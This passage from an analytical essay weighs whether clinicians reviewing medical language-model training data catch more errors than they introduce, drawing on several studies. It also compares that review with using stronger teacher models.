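The supervisors wanted to change the physicians' messages almost as often as those from the AI system, g-AMIE. They accepted 93.3 percent of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, so its 45 percent edit rate is a poor estimate of how often it was wrong.

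If reviewers each edit training data toward their own habits, the corrected items will contradict one another and may teach the student model conflicting practices. One surgeon in the cataract study noted that some colleagues ask patients to return the day after an operation and others a week later, while a hospital would want a single answer. Developers can reduce this problem by having clinicians agree on a written standard first. Clinicians comparing answers for AutoMOOVE showed only slight to fair agreement on safety, so a single reviewer's judgment of safety is weak evidence.

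A second reviewer can also find errors the first missed. If two clinicians each find 70 percent of errors independently, together they find 91 percent. If both reviewed all of *MeditronFO*, about 3 percent of items would still be wrong, including good items that either of them wrongly changed, but the review would take 35,600 hours. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some errors are hard for anyone to find.

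Who counts as an expert also matters. In the *SafeMed-R1* project, almost half of the reviewers were first- or second-year residents. The project later compared its finished model with five residents at the same stage on 30 cases involving risky medications. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist, who didn't know who had written each answer, found no clear difference in medical correctness. But they rated the model higher for medication safety, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 4 for the residents.

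This test was small and used cases written for it, and doctors can often spot a mistake in an answer even when they couldn't write a better one. Still, junior doctors may not be the best people to check a strong model's medication advice. Senior specialists would probably find more errors, but there are fewer of them and their time costs more.

### Are students better when experts review the data?

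The most direct test would be to train three copies of the same student model on the same questions. One would learn from the teacher's original answers, one from answers corrected by clinicians, and one from answers corrected by a stronger model, the main alternative to expert review. Clinicians would then count the errors in each student's replies without knowing which student wrote them. No published study seems to do all this for medical text.

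In *LLM4Sweat*, Lin and Wei-Kocsis (2025) appear to come close to testing whether expert review helps. They trained small models with and without a stage called "expert evaluation" to answer questions about hyperhidrosis, a condition that causes excessive sweating.

| Student | Accuracy without the stage | Accuracy with the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.5% | 90.0% |

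This experiment can't show whether clinicians help, however, because a language model took the place of the experts. The stage also added 40 items to the 180 in the original training set, so the students had more data as well as checked data. The test had only 80 questions, so the gains amount to five and six extra correct answers. GPT-5 had also written the original training cases based on the test questions.

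*SafeMed-R1* involved real clinicians, and its published scores can be compared at three points in training. The exam average combines scores from several Chinese medical exams, and MedSafety and MedEthics test knowledge of safe and ethical practice.

| Version of the model | Exam average | MedSafety | MedEthics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 78.3% | 78.7 | 80.0 |
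| After reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Fine-tuning on the reviewed data raised the exam average by 0.7 points. The other 1.3 points came with reinforcement learning, which used about 10,000 deliberately difficult or harmful requests and a model that scored the replies. None of the three versions was trained on the unreviewed items, so it is unclear how much of the gain from fine-tuning, if any, came from the review rather than from more medical training.

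The improvements in safety and ethics are much larger, but the fine-tuning data also included special safety and ethics sets, which seem to cover the same nine areas of safety and eleven areas of ethics as the tests. These improvements are good evidence that a model can learn from expert-scored examples of safe behavior. They don't show whether correcting the 311,088 medical explanations made a difference.

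The exams were also a poor test of that review, because clinicians spent much of their time improving explanations and the exams score only the chosen option. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues showed that explanation quality and answer accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a student model could have learned to give much better explanations without scoring any higher.

*MeditronFO* offers some indirect evidence about human input. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained two student models four times each, leaving out a different part of the dataset each time. Scores clearly fell only when they removed the existing public questions, most of which have human labels. Those questions come from the same collections as several of the tests, so practice with a familiar format could explain the result. Leaving out the cases modeled on clinicians' writing made a model judge favor the smaller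 student's answers less, but not the larger student's.

The BioMed-VITAL ablations, in which clinician-guided selection added 4.5 points, are still the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They tested preferences between image conversations, used a model as the grader, and didn't count clinical errors.

### The case for a stronger teacher

If better teachers make far fewer mistakes, item-by-item review becomes less useful and can even do harm. Reviewing an item helps on average only if the expected number of corrected errors is higher than the expected number of new ones:

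e·d > (1 − e)·f

If clinicians find 70 percent of the errors and have a 1 percent chance of spoiling a good item, review corrects more errors than it introduces only when the teacher model's error rate is above 1.4 percent. If they find only a third of the errors, that rate has to be above 2.9 percent.

| Errors before a full review | Errors after it | Clinicians' time per error removed |
|---|---|---|
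| 16.7% | 5.8% | 18 minutes |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.3 hours |
| 3% | 1.9% | 3 hours |
| 1% | 1.3% | None removed overall |

Rewriting all 533,888 answers with a new teacher would cost about $59,000 at the price Wu and colleagues paid, roughly a thirtieth of the assumed cost of a full review. This would also improve items that clinicians would not have had time to read, and developers could repeat it whenever a better model came out. Students do learn from better teachers; in HuluOPD, they gained about ten correct answers for each one they lost.

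When OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025, it tested whether doctors could improve on its models' answers. Physicians wrote replies to some of the benchmark's health conversations, either alone or with the models' replies to work from. Those who had the models' replies improved on the ones from September 2024 models, but not on the ones from o3 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Physicians who worked alone scored much lower than the models.

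If doctors couldn't improve on answers from the best models of April 2025, that is a serious challenge to expert review, because reviewers of training data have to improve a model's answers. Doctors would presumably find it even harder with the much stronger models of late 2026.

Trials of diagnosis show a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, while those with only conventional resources had 74 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

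More recent trials have better results for doctors, but they don't show that adding a doctor improves on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second. The teams still weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis that similarly found that teams of doctors and models did not reliably beat the better of the two. A developer could reasonably conclude that money for clinicians would be better spent on a stronger teacher model.

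### What clinicians can still add

A reviewer can correct some of the teacher's errors without being more accurate overall, as long as the reviewer recognizes those errors and is right about those cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on 2,133 cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from one another. If this holds for training data, a clinician can find some mistakes that a second model would repeat.

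They also give an example of how shared errors limit this benefit. Suppose a clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and a model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7 percent of cases, and the clinician would be right in about 90 percent of the cases the model gets wrong. If a hospital instead found both wrong in 1.5 percent of cases, that figure would fall to 80 percent. That is still very useful, provided the clinician judges the case before seeing the model's answer.

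The HealthBench result also depends on the test's scoring criteria, which tend to favor longer replies and don't cover every false statement. A physician could therefore remove an invented side effect and gain no points. The experiment is good evidence that doctors no longer improve the average reply by this measure, but weaker evidence about rare, dangerous errors, which are the main reason to have experts review training data.

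Reviewing training data can also be much easier than the task in the diagnostic trials. In the 2024 trial, physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. A pharmacist who checks a dose against the current guideline doesn't need to be a better diagnostician than the teacher model. A model with access to the guideline could often make the same check, so clinicians are most useful where guidelines conflict, leave room for judgment or don't exist.

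Stronger teacher models also won't automatically have a particular clinic's rules. In the cataract study, GPT-4o wrote that patients should eat nothing for six hours before surgery. A surgeon corrected this because the hospital operates under local anesthesia, requires only two hours of fasting and allows a light breakfast. Across the two editing methods, the surgeons added missing or local information 43 times and corrected wrong or ambiguous statements 27 times. A stronger model might prompt the user for the type of anesthesia, but someone still has to supply the hospital's rule. This is a reason to have clinicians write local rules into the prompt once, which takes hours, rather than read every item.

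People also remain responsible for patients. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans" and the European Union's requirement that humans oversee high-risk AI, including diagnostic systems. These rules cover how a system is used, so they don't require developers to have clinicians read its training data. But a hospital that is responsible for a model's advice has good reason to ask who checked the data, what they found and how many errors they were likely to miss.

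That paper also warns that people who mostly approve a machine's work may gradually lose the skill to check it. The risk grows as teacher models improve, because a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred items gets little practice at finding errors. Developers can mix known errors into the items that clinicians review, to give them practice and measure how many errors they catch.
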